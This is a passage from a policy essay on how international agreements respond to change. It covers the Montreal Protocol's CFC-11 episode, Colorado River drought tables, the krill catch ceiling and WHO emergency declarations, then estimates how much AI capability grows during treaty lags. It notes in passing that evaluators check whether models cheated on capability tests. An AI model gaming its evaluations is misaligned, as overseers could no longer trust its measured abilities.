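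Binding limits were probably necessary for scheduled reviews to tighten the Montreal Protocol, but such limits only work on countries that are willing to accept them and stay. Under Montreal the parties make a single decision that binds all of them, whereas under Paris each government writes its own pledge. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that preceded Paris, also had binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and Japan and Russia declined to take on new targets when the first ones ran out.

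Governments were willing to tighten the Protocol largely because the costs were low and a few companies in a few countries made most of the world's CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that complying with the 1987 limits would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3 trillion, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have had a net gain of more than $1 trillion even if it had acted alone. These figures depend heavily on how the agency valued lives saved far in the future, but reasonable changes to the method wouldn't close such a wide gap. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply most of the world's energy, and dozens of governments depend on the income from selling them. Alberto Troccoli, who heads the World Energy & Meteorology Council, similarly called it "extremely challenging" to extend the ozone approach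 to problems that span so many sectors, in NE Global's *UN says ozone layer recovery is on track*.

The main objection to this explanation is that cheap substitutes were partly a result of the treaty. DuPont had shelved much of its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it as negotiations advanced. Once the 1987 limits guaranteed a market for substitutes, chemical companies hurried to supply it, and the technology panel could report faster progress in each assessment. On this view, the reviews deserve credit because companies knew that the parties would revisit the limits and would probably tighten them.

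I find no clean way to separate the two effects, and probably nobody could.

Methyl bromide does suggest a limit to what the reviews could do. Companies selling alternatives to it also had a guaranteed market, yet for years growers resisted giving it up. Binding limits and regular reviews seem to speed up the search for a substitute when a reasonably good one is within reach.

### CFC-11, the emissions that nobody reported

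By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs, apart from exempted uses. Reported production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, was close to zero. Old foam and refrigerators were still leaking the gas, but these leaks should have shrunk slowly as the equipment wore out.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka at NOAA reported that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. CFC-11 breaks down at a known rate, so scientists can work out yearly emissions from how quickly its concentration falls. After 2012 the fall slowed by about half, and the team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter.

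The measurements also helped locate the source of the emissions. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a northern source. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 also carried other pollutants typical of eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam companies and, within two months of the NOAA study, named eighteen that admitted using the banned chemical. A year later, scientists using stations in South Korea and Japan traced about half of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

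At their yearly meeting in November 2018, the parties asked the science and technology panels for special reports on CFC-11 instead of waiting for the next assessment. China inspected foam factories and closed illegal producers. Global emissions dropped sharply in 2019, to about their 2008–2012 average. In a briefing to the parties, EIA (2021) confirmed that concentrations were falling again, but warned that nobody knew the exact scale of the illegal emissions or how much CFC-11 remained in foam, from which it would leak for years.

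The response lag was about seven years, and scientists needed nearly six of those to detect the problem. The parties then took six months to act, and emissions fell within about a year. The 2014 assessment came out on schedule while emissions were rising, but it didn't report the increase. Independent measurements of the air exposed the problem, and more frequent reviews might not have helped much because the panels would have been reading the same national reports of almost no production.

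Nothing in the treaty required the parties to respond when those measurements contradicted the reports. They responded quickly because the evidence was strong, the chemical was already illegal, and publicity put pressure on one government that was able to stop the emissions. China's record on other CFCs is better. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* that the country's CFC-12 emissions have kept falling.

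The parties have responded more slowly to HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product of making a refrigerant. Scientists reported in 2020 that far more of it was reaching the air than countries' reports implied. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the gap remained in November 2026, when the parties encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily and asked the science panel for more analysis. A rule that started an investigation whenever measured emissions exceeded reported ones by a set amount would have applied to both gases.

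Such a rule would need monitoring stations, and the network is shrinking. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the long-term recovery. Researchers could trace CFC-11 to two provinces because stations in South Korea and Japan happened to be downwind. Much of the Global South has no such coverage. The parties discussed new stations there at the same November meeting but adopted no decision, because they couldn't agree on issues like how host countries would run them.

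## What happens when a treaty's trigger is reached?

The Montreal Protocol had no rule for what should follow when measured CFC-11 emissions exceeded reported ones, so its parties worked out a response afterwards. Three other agreements have triggers that were written in advance, and each has since been reached more than once. On the Colorado River and in the Antarctic krill fishery, the trigger is a number. The consequence followed on time, but by then it no longer dealt with the main problem. For international health emergencies, the trigger is a judgement by the head of the World Health Organization (WHO). That judgement came late in the two best-known cases, and many governments did little when it came.

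### Lake Mead and Mexico's share of the Colorado

Minute 323, the 2017 agreement between the United States and Mexico, has several thresholds besides the one at 1,075 feet. If the August forecast puts Lake Mead at or below 1,090 feet on the coming 1 January, Mexico starts leaving water in the system as savings it can recover later. Outright cuts start at 1,075 feet and grow below 1,050 and again below 1,025. The table combines the two sets of figures that IBWC adopted, in acre-feet, and also shows what users in Arizona, California and Nevada give up at the same levels.

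| Forecast level (feet) | Mexico's cut | Mexico's recoverable savings | Mexico's total | US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,075 to 1,090 | 0 | 41,000 | 41,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,050 to 1,075 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 | 533,000 |
| 1,045 to 1,050 | 70,000 | 34,000 | 104,000 | 617,000 |
| 1,040 to 1,045 | 70,000 | 76,000 | 146,000 | 867,000 |
| 1,035 to 1,040 | 70,000 | 84,000 | 154,000 | 917,000 |
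| 1,030 to 1,035 | 70,000 | 92,000 | 162,000 | 967,000 |
| 1,025 to 1,030 | 70,000 | 101,000 | 171,000 | 1,017,000 |
| Below 1,025 | 125,000 | 150,000 | 275,000 | 1,100,000 |

Nobody has to declare a threshold reached, since the commission simply reads the amounts off the table.

The driest forecast under these rules, made in August 2022, was between 1,045 and 1,050 feet. IBWC's *Colorado River Drought Triggers More Water Delivery Reductions* (2022) lists the resulting cuts for 2023. Mexico lost 70,000 acre-feet outright and left another 34,000 as savings, which reduced its deliveries by about 7%, from 1.5 million acre-feet to 1.396 million. American users gave up 617,000 acre-feet, a little over 8% of their normal 7.5 million.

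Mexico could soften the outright cut by drawing on water it had stored in earlier years, but the agreement limits this in a way that other drafters might copy. Mexico can't draw on its reserve if that would push the forecast below a level at which cuts begin or grow, because doing so would trigger a cut for everybody. Below 1,025 feet, it can't draw on the reserve at all.

The commission applied the table every year from 2022 to 2026. But when officials announced the 2023 cuts, the largest so far, they warned that the cuts weren't enough. Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the big reservoir upstream, had both reached record lows, and officials feared that within a few years the water could drop too low for the dams to release it easily. The negotiators had acknowledged in the 2017 agreement that its savings plan might be insufficient.

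The two governments therefore had to negotiate after all. A joint working group started looking for further savings in late 2021. IBWC (2024) announced Minute 330, under which Mexico would save another 400,000 acre-feet between 2023 and 2026 and the United States would save about 3 million. Mexico's negotiated savings were larger than the 344,000 acre-feet the table required from it over those four years, though some of the extra water goes into Mexico's own reserve. The agreement took more than two years to reach, whereas the table's cuts took effect within five months of each forecast.

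The weather in 2026 then showed the drawback of using one forecast a year. IBWC's *2026 Colorado River Water Allocations Announced for the United States and Mexico* (2025) based that year's reductions on a Lake Mead forecast of 1,055.88 feet, so Mexico owed 80,000 acre-feet under the table, plus at least 67,000 under Minute 330. The following winter's snowpack was the lowest on record. By July, according to the Colorado River Commission of Nevada (2026), forecasters expected the lake to end the year at about 1,037 feet. ABC News' *Lake Mead, nation's largest reservoir, reaches its lowest water level on record* (2026) reports that it fell to its lowest level on record in early August. At 1,037 feet, Mexico would have owed 154,000 acre-feet under the table, almost twice as much. But nobody had to recalculate until the next August forecast, which governs 2027.

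Lake Mead fell partly for lack of snow and partly because the US Department of the Interior cut the release from Lake Powell, which feeds it, from 7.48 million acre-feet to 6 million. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *August 2026 Most Probable 24-Month Study* (2026), the department acted because Lake Powell was heading below 3,500 feet, and rules adopted in 2024 let it change the release during the year. The Nevada commission equates 613,000 acre-feet with about 8 feet of Lake Mead. At that ratio, the cut lowered Lake Mead by about 19 feet, enough to move Mexico down several rows of the table.

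The department had good reasons for doing this, and users in Arizona, California and Nevada also face bigger cuts at low levels. Still, one party can move the indicator that determines how much water the other gets. Minute 323 partly addresses this by requiring the United States to explain the natural causes of a low forecast, but it doesn't adjust the forecast for American decisions upstream.

Minute 323's tables expire at the end of 2026, and Minute 334 replaces them with the flat cut of 250,000 acre-feet a year for 2027 and 2028. That is about 60% more than Mexico would have had to give up at 1,037 feet, and slightly less than the 275,000 acre-feet the old table required below 1,025 feet. The American cut has also grown, but by a smaller proportion. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) sets it at 1.25 million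 acre-feet a year, above the highest figure in the old table. Each country loses one-sixth of its normal share.

Like Minute 334, the new American rules use reservoir levels mainly to start consultations. This retreat from automatic cuts is partly political. Fox 13's *U.S. and Mexico strike Colorado River deal* (2026) reports that the seven American states on the river couldn't agree on how to share it. The department therefore imposed its own rules, and Nevada sued. Officials expect to write new rules every two years until the states reach a deal. Audubon's *In a Time of Crisis, the U.S. and Mexico Renew Their Commitment* notes that Minute 334's two-year term fits that timetable. A flat cut is also defensible on its merits, since almost any plausible forecast would have called for a large cut with the lake this low, and farmers can at least plan around a fixed one. But the river, once a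 clear example of an automatic trigger, now has something closer to a renegotiation every two years.

### The krill fishery's 620,000 tonnes

Krill are small, shrimp-like crustaceans that whales, penguins and seals eat in enormous quantities. Companies catch them for omega-3 supplements and fish feed. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages the fishery, and its 27 members decide by consensus.

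Its indicator is the total catch each season, from December to November, in four large areas of the South Atlantic sector, and the threshold is 620,000 tonnes. Ships report their catches to CCAMLR's secretariat, which adds them up and announces when fishing must stop. The fishery then stays closed until the next season.

In 1991 CCAMLR's members limited the krill catch to 1.5 million tonnes and agreed that, if it passed 620,000, they would have to set separate limits for smaller areas. They worried that ships might take too much from one place, even if krill were plentiful overall. Reaching 620,000 tonnes was originally supposed to prompt that decision, which is why the members still call it the "trigger level". In 2000, according to CCAMLR's history of the fishery, they turned it into a ceiling. CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024) keeps that ceiling in place until the members agree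 on how to divide the much larger overall limit among smaller areas, which they haven't yet done.

For a long time this hardly mattered, because the Soviet fleet had disappeared in the early 1990s and catches stayed far below the trigger level of 620,000 tonnes. As catches grew again in the 2000s, the members adopted a stopgap, Conservation Measure 51-07, which capped the catch in each area. The cap was 25% of the trigger level, or 155,000 tonnes, around the Antarctic Peninsula, and 45%, 45% and 15% in the other three areas. The four caps add up to 130%, so the fleet had some choice of where to fish but couldn't take the whole catch from one area.

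That measure had an expiry date. Members failed to agree on renewing it at the October 2024 meeting, according to *Krill fishing in the Southern Ocean is breaking records and raising alarm* by the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), which campaigns for stricter limits. The next season, ships could fish wherever krill were densest, and the catch reached 620,000 tonnes for the first time. The fishery closed on 1 August 2025, four months early. Governments had also failed to approve a new management plan at the 2024 meeting, according to PBS's *Antarctica's krill fishery shut down after record catch triggers early closure*.

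The closure worked as a limit on the total catch. If ships had kept up their pace until the end of November, they would have caught roughly another 300,000 tonnes, although sea ice would probably have slowed them. But the closure did not control where the catch came from, which had worried members since 1991. A single limit for everyone may even concentrate fishing further, because a company that holds back may find the fishery closed before it has caught much. Companies therefore have a reason to go straight to the best grounds at the start of the season.

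The members have had two annual meetings since then and haven't fixed it. CCAMLR's own Scientific Committee judged the concentrated fishing "not precautionary", according to Fish Focus, but the 2025 meeting did not agree on a replacement for the lapsed measure. ORCA's *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second year running* (2026) reports that the fishery closed early again the next season, on 12 August 2026, with more than three months left.

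The October 2026 meeting in Hobart also ended without new krill rules. In *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*, Heilprin (2026) describes growing pressure to expand the catch. Heath (2026) reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* that the members failed for the tenth year in a row to create a new marine protected area. Campaigners quoted in Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026) are hopeful about 2027, though their role gives them a reason to sound optimistic.

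The consensus requirement had opposite effects on the two rules because their terms differed. The 620,000-tonne ceiling stays in force until the members agree on a replacement, so a deadlock preserves it. The rule that spread the catch had an expiry date, so it lapsed when the members could not agree. Because each of the 27 members had a veto, any member that wanted the rule to end could block its renewal, even though an expiry date is supposed to force a decision.

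Companies and campaigners both dislike the trigger level, for opposite reasons. Maritime Review puts it at about 11% of CCAMLR's precautionary catch limit of 5.61 million tonnes, and under 1% of the roughly 63 million tonnes of krill that a 2019 survey estimated for the region. On those figures, the fleet stops fishing far too early. Campaigners reply that penguins feeding chicks can swim only a limited distance from their colonies, so krill a thousand kilometres away are no use to them.

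These arguments don't really conflict, because the total could be far too low for the region as a whole and still too high for the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula. The members haven't changed the figure since 1991, although the amount of krill varies a lot between years and places. The figure is a cautious and easily enforced ceiling on the total catch, but it doesn't measure harm to penguins or whales.

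### The international health emergency

The trigger in the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, is a *public health emergency of international concern*. The treaty defines this as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases, deaths or affected countries.

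A government that detects an outbreak assesses whether it is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO's director-general may then convene an emergency committee of outside experts. The committee gives advice, the affected country presents its view, and the director-general decides.

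A declaration formally results in temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers or keeping borders open. Governments don't have to follow them, and they lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them. A declaration also tends to bring money and attention, but the regulations don't guarantee either.

Guinea notified WHO of an Ebola outbreak on 23 March 2014. By the end of the month, it had reported more than a hundred suspected cases, and Liberia had confirmed its first. In June, Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity treating many of the patients, called the epidemic out of control. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency on 8 August, four and a half months after the notification. By then the disease had killed nearly a thousand people, and it eventually killed more than 11,000.

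WHO delayed even though its officials were already discussing a declaration in early June, according to internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015. They worried that a declaration would anger the affected governments and damage their economies. This fear was reasonable, since nearly a quarter of WHO's members later imposed travel bans or similar measures that WHO had not recommended. In 2009, WHO had declared an emergency over swine flu within days, and over the next few years critics accused it of overreacting to a disease that was mild for most people. That criticism may well have made officials more hesitant in 2014.

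**COVID-19, 2020.** WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, "given its restrictive and binary nature", and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency then. A week later the committee met again and recommended a declaration, which Tedros made on 30 January. Confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818 in that week, though more testing accounts for some of the increase.

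WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency about a month after the first reports, faster than it had for Ebola in 2014. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that WHO could have done so by 22 January 2020, but it was more critical of what followed the declaration. Most governments waited to see whether the virus would reach them, and the panel called February a lost month. Many began to act in earnest only in March, when hospitals in Italy were filling up and WHO started using the word "pandemic". Governments seem to have responded more to that word than to the formal declaration, even though it had no legal meaning under the International Health Regulations at the time.

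The panel found that the alarm came late and the response to it was weak. Earlier reviews had concentrated on the alarm. In 2015, the panel that examined WHO's handling of Ebola recommended an intermediate level of alert, so that WHO could warn the world without declaring a global emergency. A second review in 2016 proposed a similar "international public health alert". In 2021, a committee reviewing the regulations after COVID-19 suggested a "world alert and response notice" for events that didn't meet the criteria for an emergency.

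All these proposals are based on the idea that if officials can only choose between saying nothing and issuing the highest alert, they will wait until they are sure, and by then the disease will have spread. The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 supports this. The emergency committee declined three times to recommend a declaration, the third time in June 2019, after the virus had crossed into Uganda. The committee's acting chair explained that members saw little to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose, because neighbouring countries might close their borders. WHO declared the emergency a month later, when more than 1,600 people had died.

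An intermediate alert level has weaknesses too. Governments that ignored WHO's highest alert in February 2020 might have found a lower one even easier to ignore. A committee reluctant to declare an emergency could also issue the lower alert when the evidence already supported the higher one. The Independent Panel wanted WHO to rely on clear, published criteria and to declare an emergency as a precaution when the evidence was uncertain.

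Governments eventually added a level above the existing alarm. The amendments they adopted on 1 June 2024 created the *pandemic emergency*, which the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* describes as a new warning level. Negotiators had also discussed a lower level, an "early action alert" for less certain events, but dropped it. The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025, though not for the United States, which rejected them.

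To declare a pandemic emergency, the director-general must find that an event is already an international emergency and that a communicable disease is causing it. The disease must also be doing, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. Finally, it must require rapid international action that goes beyond health ministries. The "high risk" wording lets WHO declare the emergency before the damage occurs. But the new level doesn't help with an outbreak like the one in Guinea in April 2014, when officials needed a less dramatic warning.

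The amendments do more about what happens after a declaration. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, stresses that they give WHO no new powers but should help countries get fair and timely access to vaccines, tests and treatments. They also set up a mechanism to coordinate funding.

The separate Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, sets a firmer consequence. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were producing, at least half of that as a donation. This would be the first large consequence agreed in advance for a WHO emergency declaration. But it depends on an annex that governments left for later negotiation, and the agreement needs 60 ratifications before it takes effect.

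### Comparing the three triggers

| | Lake Mead | Krill | Health emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before the consequence | Over four months from forecast to cut | Days | One month (COVID-19) or four and a half (Ebola) before a declaration, often weeks more before governments acted |
| Did it happen? | Yes, every year | Yes, both times | WHO issued recommendations, and many governments ignored them |
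| Age of the rule when it was first reached | About four years | 34 years | Two years (2009 flu) |
| What failed | Cuts too small | Limit on the wrong thing | Late decision, weak response |

The numerical triggers in the table had much easier consequences to carry out than the triggers that relied on judgement, so the table alone doesn't show that numbers work better. The United States runs the dams on the Colorado, so an American operator makes Mexico's cut by releasing less water. About eleven ships fished for krill in 2026, and they report their catches as they go. After a health declaration, nearly two hundred governments each have to do something expensive, often before they have any cases. An automatic declaration on 20 January 2020 would have raised the alarm earlier, but it would not have made anyone stockpile masks.

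A numerical trigger would probably have led WHO to declare some emergencies sooner. Suppose the regulations had required a declaration once a dangerous new outbreak reached 100 cases and crossed a border. WHO would have declared the Ebola emergency around the end of March 2014, more than four months earlier than it did. It would have declared the COVID-19 emergency ten days earlier, on 20 January 2020, when it had counted 282 cases in four countries. However, it is easy to choose a good threshold with hindsight, and somebody would still have to judge whether an outbreak was "dangerous" and "new". Without those words, the rule would require declarations for ordinary outbreaks of measles and cholera several times a year, and governments would soon ignore WHO's declarations.

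Vague criteria have a large advantage over numbers because they don't go out of date. The same two-part definition covered flu, polio, Ebola, Zika, COVID-19 and mpox, and nobody drafting it had to guess which disease would come next. The Colorado table's drafters knew exactly what they were measuring and still chose cuts that were too small within five years. AI capability thresholds could go out of date in the same way, and their drafters know far less about what is coming.

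Judgement becomes a problem when the people deciding whether a trigger has been reached also have to worry about the consequences. In June 2019 the WHO committee was asked whether an outbreak met the definition of an emergency, but it answered whether declaring one would do more good than harm. The Bureau of Reclamation's forecasters can't easily do the same, because their model doesn't include Mexican farmers' incomes and they publish a new forecast every month whatever it implies. WHO could get some of this protection by having one group publish a finding on whether the criteria were met, and then having the director-general decide what to recommend.

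All three agreements eventually needed repair, and the speed of repair depended on how many governments had to agree. Two governments took a little over two years to add to the Colorado cuts. The parties to the health regulations took ten years after the first call for a graded alarm to bring a new level into force, and it wasn't the level the reviewers had asked for. CCAMLR's members have been trying to divide the krill limit among smaller areas since before the trigger was first reached, and any one member can still block the division.

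## How much does AI change while a treaty waits to respond?

Responding took a few days when the krill fishery reached its ceiling, and about seven years for the illegal CFC-11 emissions. The ozone layer changes slowly enough that a delay of a year or two is tolerable, but AI models improve so quickly that the same delay could leave an agreement covering systems nobody uses any more.

### Adding up the lag

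Suppose the parties hold a review every T months. A change is equally likely to happen at any point between two reviews, so the average wait for the next review is T/2 months. The total lag also includes the time the parties take to assess the change, negotiate a response and bring the new rules into force. With an event trigger, the wait for a review is replaced by the time somebody takes to detect the event. If a capability doubles every d months, it grows during the total lag by a factor of 2^(lag/d).

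The table uses d = 6, so capability doubles twice a year. It allows 24 months for a negotiated response and two months for a pre-agreed consequence, and assumes that monitors detect an event within a month.

| Design | Average wait | Time to respond | Lag | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-yearly reviews, then negotiation | 30 months | 24 months | 54 months | 512-fold |
| Yearly reviews, then negotiation | 6 months | 24 months | 30 months | 32-fold |
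| Event trigger, then negotiation | 1 month | 24 months | 25 months | 18-fold |
| Yearly reviews, pre-agreed consequence | 6 months | 2 months | 8 months | 2.5-fold |
| Event trigger, pre-agreed consequence | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 1.4-fold |

Two years is not a pessimistic guess for a negotiation, because the United States and Mexico took slightly longer to agree to add to the Colorado River cuts, with only two countries involved. The guess of two months for a pre-agreed consequence to take effect is longer than the krill closure took and shorter than the Colorado cuts took.

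Governments that hold yearly reviews and negotiate afterwards can save 22 months by keeping the reviews and agreeing on the consequence in advance. Replacing the reviews with a trigger saves only five months.

Whether a trigger or a pre-agreed consequence saves more time depends on how often the parties meet. When reviews are five years apart, a change waits 30 months on average for the next one. A trigger then saves 29 months, more than a pre-agreed consequence would. On these figures, the two save the same amount of time when reviews are 46 months apart.

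The averages also make slow designs look better than they are. A change that happens just after a five-yearly review is not reviewed for another five years. Negotiation brings the total lag to 84 months, enough for 14 doublings, or more than 16,000-fold growth. With yearly reviews and a pre-agreed consequence, the worst case is 14 months and about fivefold growth.

### How fast are the models improving?

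*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of AI ability for which a doubling time can be calculated, the length of the tasks that a model can do. Kwa, West and colleagues work with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. This length is the time people need, used as a measure of the task's difficulty for them, and the model usually finishes much faster.

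*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of GPT-5, released 29 months later, at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. Between the two releases, the horizon doubled about every 5.7 months, close to the six months used in the table.

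Other estimates are slower or faster. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and thought progress might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 131 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023. The old tasks gave 165 days for the same period, so the choice of tasks alone changed the estimate by more than a month.

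If the doubling time were 4.3 months, five-yearly reviews followed by negotiation would allow roughly 6,000-fold growth instead of 512-fold. A trigger with a pre-agreed consequence would allow 1.6-fold growth instead of 1.4-fold. Faster progress is a much bigger problem for slow designs because halving the doubling time squares the growth factor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI progress at that company has become twice as fast. If the same happened to AI progress in general, the table's 2.5-fold growth would become 6.3-fold, and its 18-fold growth would become more than 300-fold.

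These numbers measure task length, so a model with a 500 times longer horizon isn't necessarily 500 times as useful or dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can grade, and METR found that models do worse on messier work. Its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours because the set has few tasks that the newest models can't do. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described the capabilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

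The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The scale has no natural zero, so doubling a score has no meaning. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, found that the best score had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The best models without this training had improved by only 6 points a year.

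If the best models improve by 14 points a year, five-yearly reviews followed by negotiation would lag them by 63 points, more than the 48 points between GPT-4 (126) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (174). Yearly reviews with a pre-agreed consequence would lag by about 9 points, and a trigger with the same consequence by 3.5. The ranking is the same as in the table because it depends only on the lags.

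Progress on the index is also uneven. Between August 2025 and June 2026, a new model broke the record about every six weeks, often by only a point or two. The record then rose from 162 in June to 174 on 9 November, about twice as much as it would have at 14 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that the November score is a single data point. According to the same issue, the computing capacity added each quarter is doubling about every nine months, so an agreement based on computing power would have to keep up with slightly slower change.

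The most extreme case is ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test in which a model has to play unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a second setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% on the first and 100% on the second. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, describes the perfect score as depending on the second setup.

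An annual review in March 2026 would have recorded almost no ability at these games, and the 2027 review would record close to the maximum score. Percentage scores make the change look more sudden than it is, because a model can improve for years at the skills a test requires before it passes any part of it. But participants in a yearly review would see only the two scores.

High scores also don't translate directly into useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. An agreement on AI would therefore have to specify which kind of progress it tracks. The measures here change at different rates, but all of them change a lot in the 54 months of the slowest design.

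### The bodies that already review AI

Several bodies already assess AI on a timetable, and most meet or report far more often than the five years between Paris stocktakes.

The oldest is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In between, the team published two shorter "Key Updates", in October and November 2025, because it found the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year. Even so, readers waited more than eight months after the first edition for anything new.

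The UN General Assembly created two more bodies in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members and publishes a summary of the evidence every year. Its co-chairs can also brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The panel presents its report to the Dialogue, a yearly meeting of governments and others. The Assembly scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

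With a yearly report, a new development waits six months on average to be covered, plus the time needed to write and check the report. That is short by treaty standards. But neither the safety report nor the UN panel can change anyone's obligations, and the Assembly asked the panel to be "non-prescriptive". Their findings go to governments that have no agreed procedure for acting on them.

The European Union's AI Act attaches reviews to binding rules. As adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether to change the list of banned practices and the list of high-risk uses. The Commission can amend the high-risk list itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period either can extend to six. The Commission has to propose a new law to change the list of banned practices.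 A review of the whole Act is due by August 2029 and then every four years.

A new law takes much longer. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024, about 39 months later. If reviews took place every four years, the average wait for one would add two years, bringing the total to 63 months. If capability doubled every six months, it would grow about 1,400-fold in that time. The EU could legislate faster a second time, or act before the review is due, but its experience so far suggests that the table's two years for negotiation is optimistic.

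The Act's own history shows how long a response can take. The 2021 proposal contained almost nothing on general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators added obligations for the developers of such models. Those obligations began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later. The legislators were lucky that the Act was still a draft. If ChatGPT had appeared a year after the Act was passed, the lag would probably have been longer.

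### When a trigger beats a timetable

Engineers face a similar choice when they design control systems. A timer can switch the heating on every hour, or a thermostat can switch it on when the room gets cold. Åström and Bernhardsson (2002), in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems*, asked which method keeps a system closer to its target if both make the same number of corrections.

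In the simplest case, a quantity drifts up and down at random, and each correction puts it straight back on target. The methods are compared by their variance, the average squared distance from the target. Without corrections, the variance grows in proportion to time, so in suitable units it is t after time t. If the controller corrects at regular intervals of length h, the variance rises from 0 to h in each interval, so it averages h/2.

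An event-based controller instead waits until the quantity is a distance a from the target, in either direction. This takes a² on average, and the average variance is a²/6. The comparison is fair when a² equals h, because both controllers then make equally many corrections. The event-based controller then has a variance of h/6, a third of the timer's.

The timer does worse because it makes many corrections when the quantity is already near the target, and none when a large error appears between two dates. According to *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026), later researchers proved that correcting whenever the error reaches a fixed size is the best possible rule for this kind of process when the average rate of corrections is limited, though the proof again relies on simplified conditions.

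Treaties don't meet those conditions, starting with the assumption of an instant response. Suppose each correction takes effect a time L after the measurement it is based on. The quantity keeps drifting during the delay, which adds L to the variance with either method. If the delay is as long as the average interval between corrections, the variance is 1.5h with the timer and about 1.17h with the trigger, so the trigger's advantage shrinks from two-thirds to 22%. With a delay twice as long, it is only 13%. A trigger is still better, but it offers little benefit to governments that respond slowly.

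Åström and Bernhardsson's controller also monitors the quantity constantly, but no one monitors AI models that closely. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a time horizon, because its staff have to set up the model, repeat failed runs and check whether the model cheated. It doesn't measure every model either. After its May 2026 update, METR listed GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon, while a version of GPT-5.5 held the record on Epoch's index. A treaty body that relied on such tests could have lacked a figure for the strongest model on the market.

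Gaps like this matter more for a trigger than for a review. Governments can take an unfired trigger as a sign that no response is needed only if they know that somebody is measuring. For years, the countries' own reports gave no warning that CFC-11 emissions were rising.

The model also assumes that its quantity is as likely to fall as to rise, while AI capability mostly rises. If capability rose at a perfectly steady rate, governments could work out when it would reach a threshold and put that date in the agreement, and a trigger would gain them nothing. A trigger has an advantage only when capability changes unexpectedly, as with the jump on Epoch's index between June and November 2026.

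### What false alarms cost

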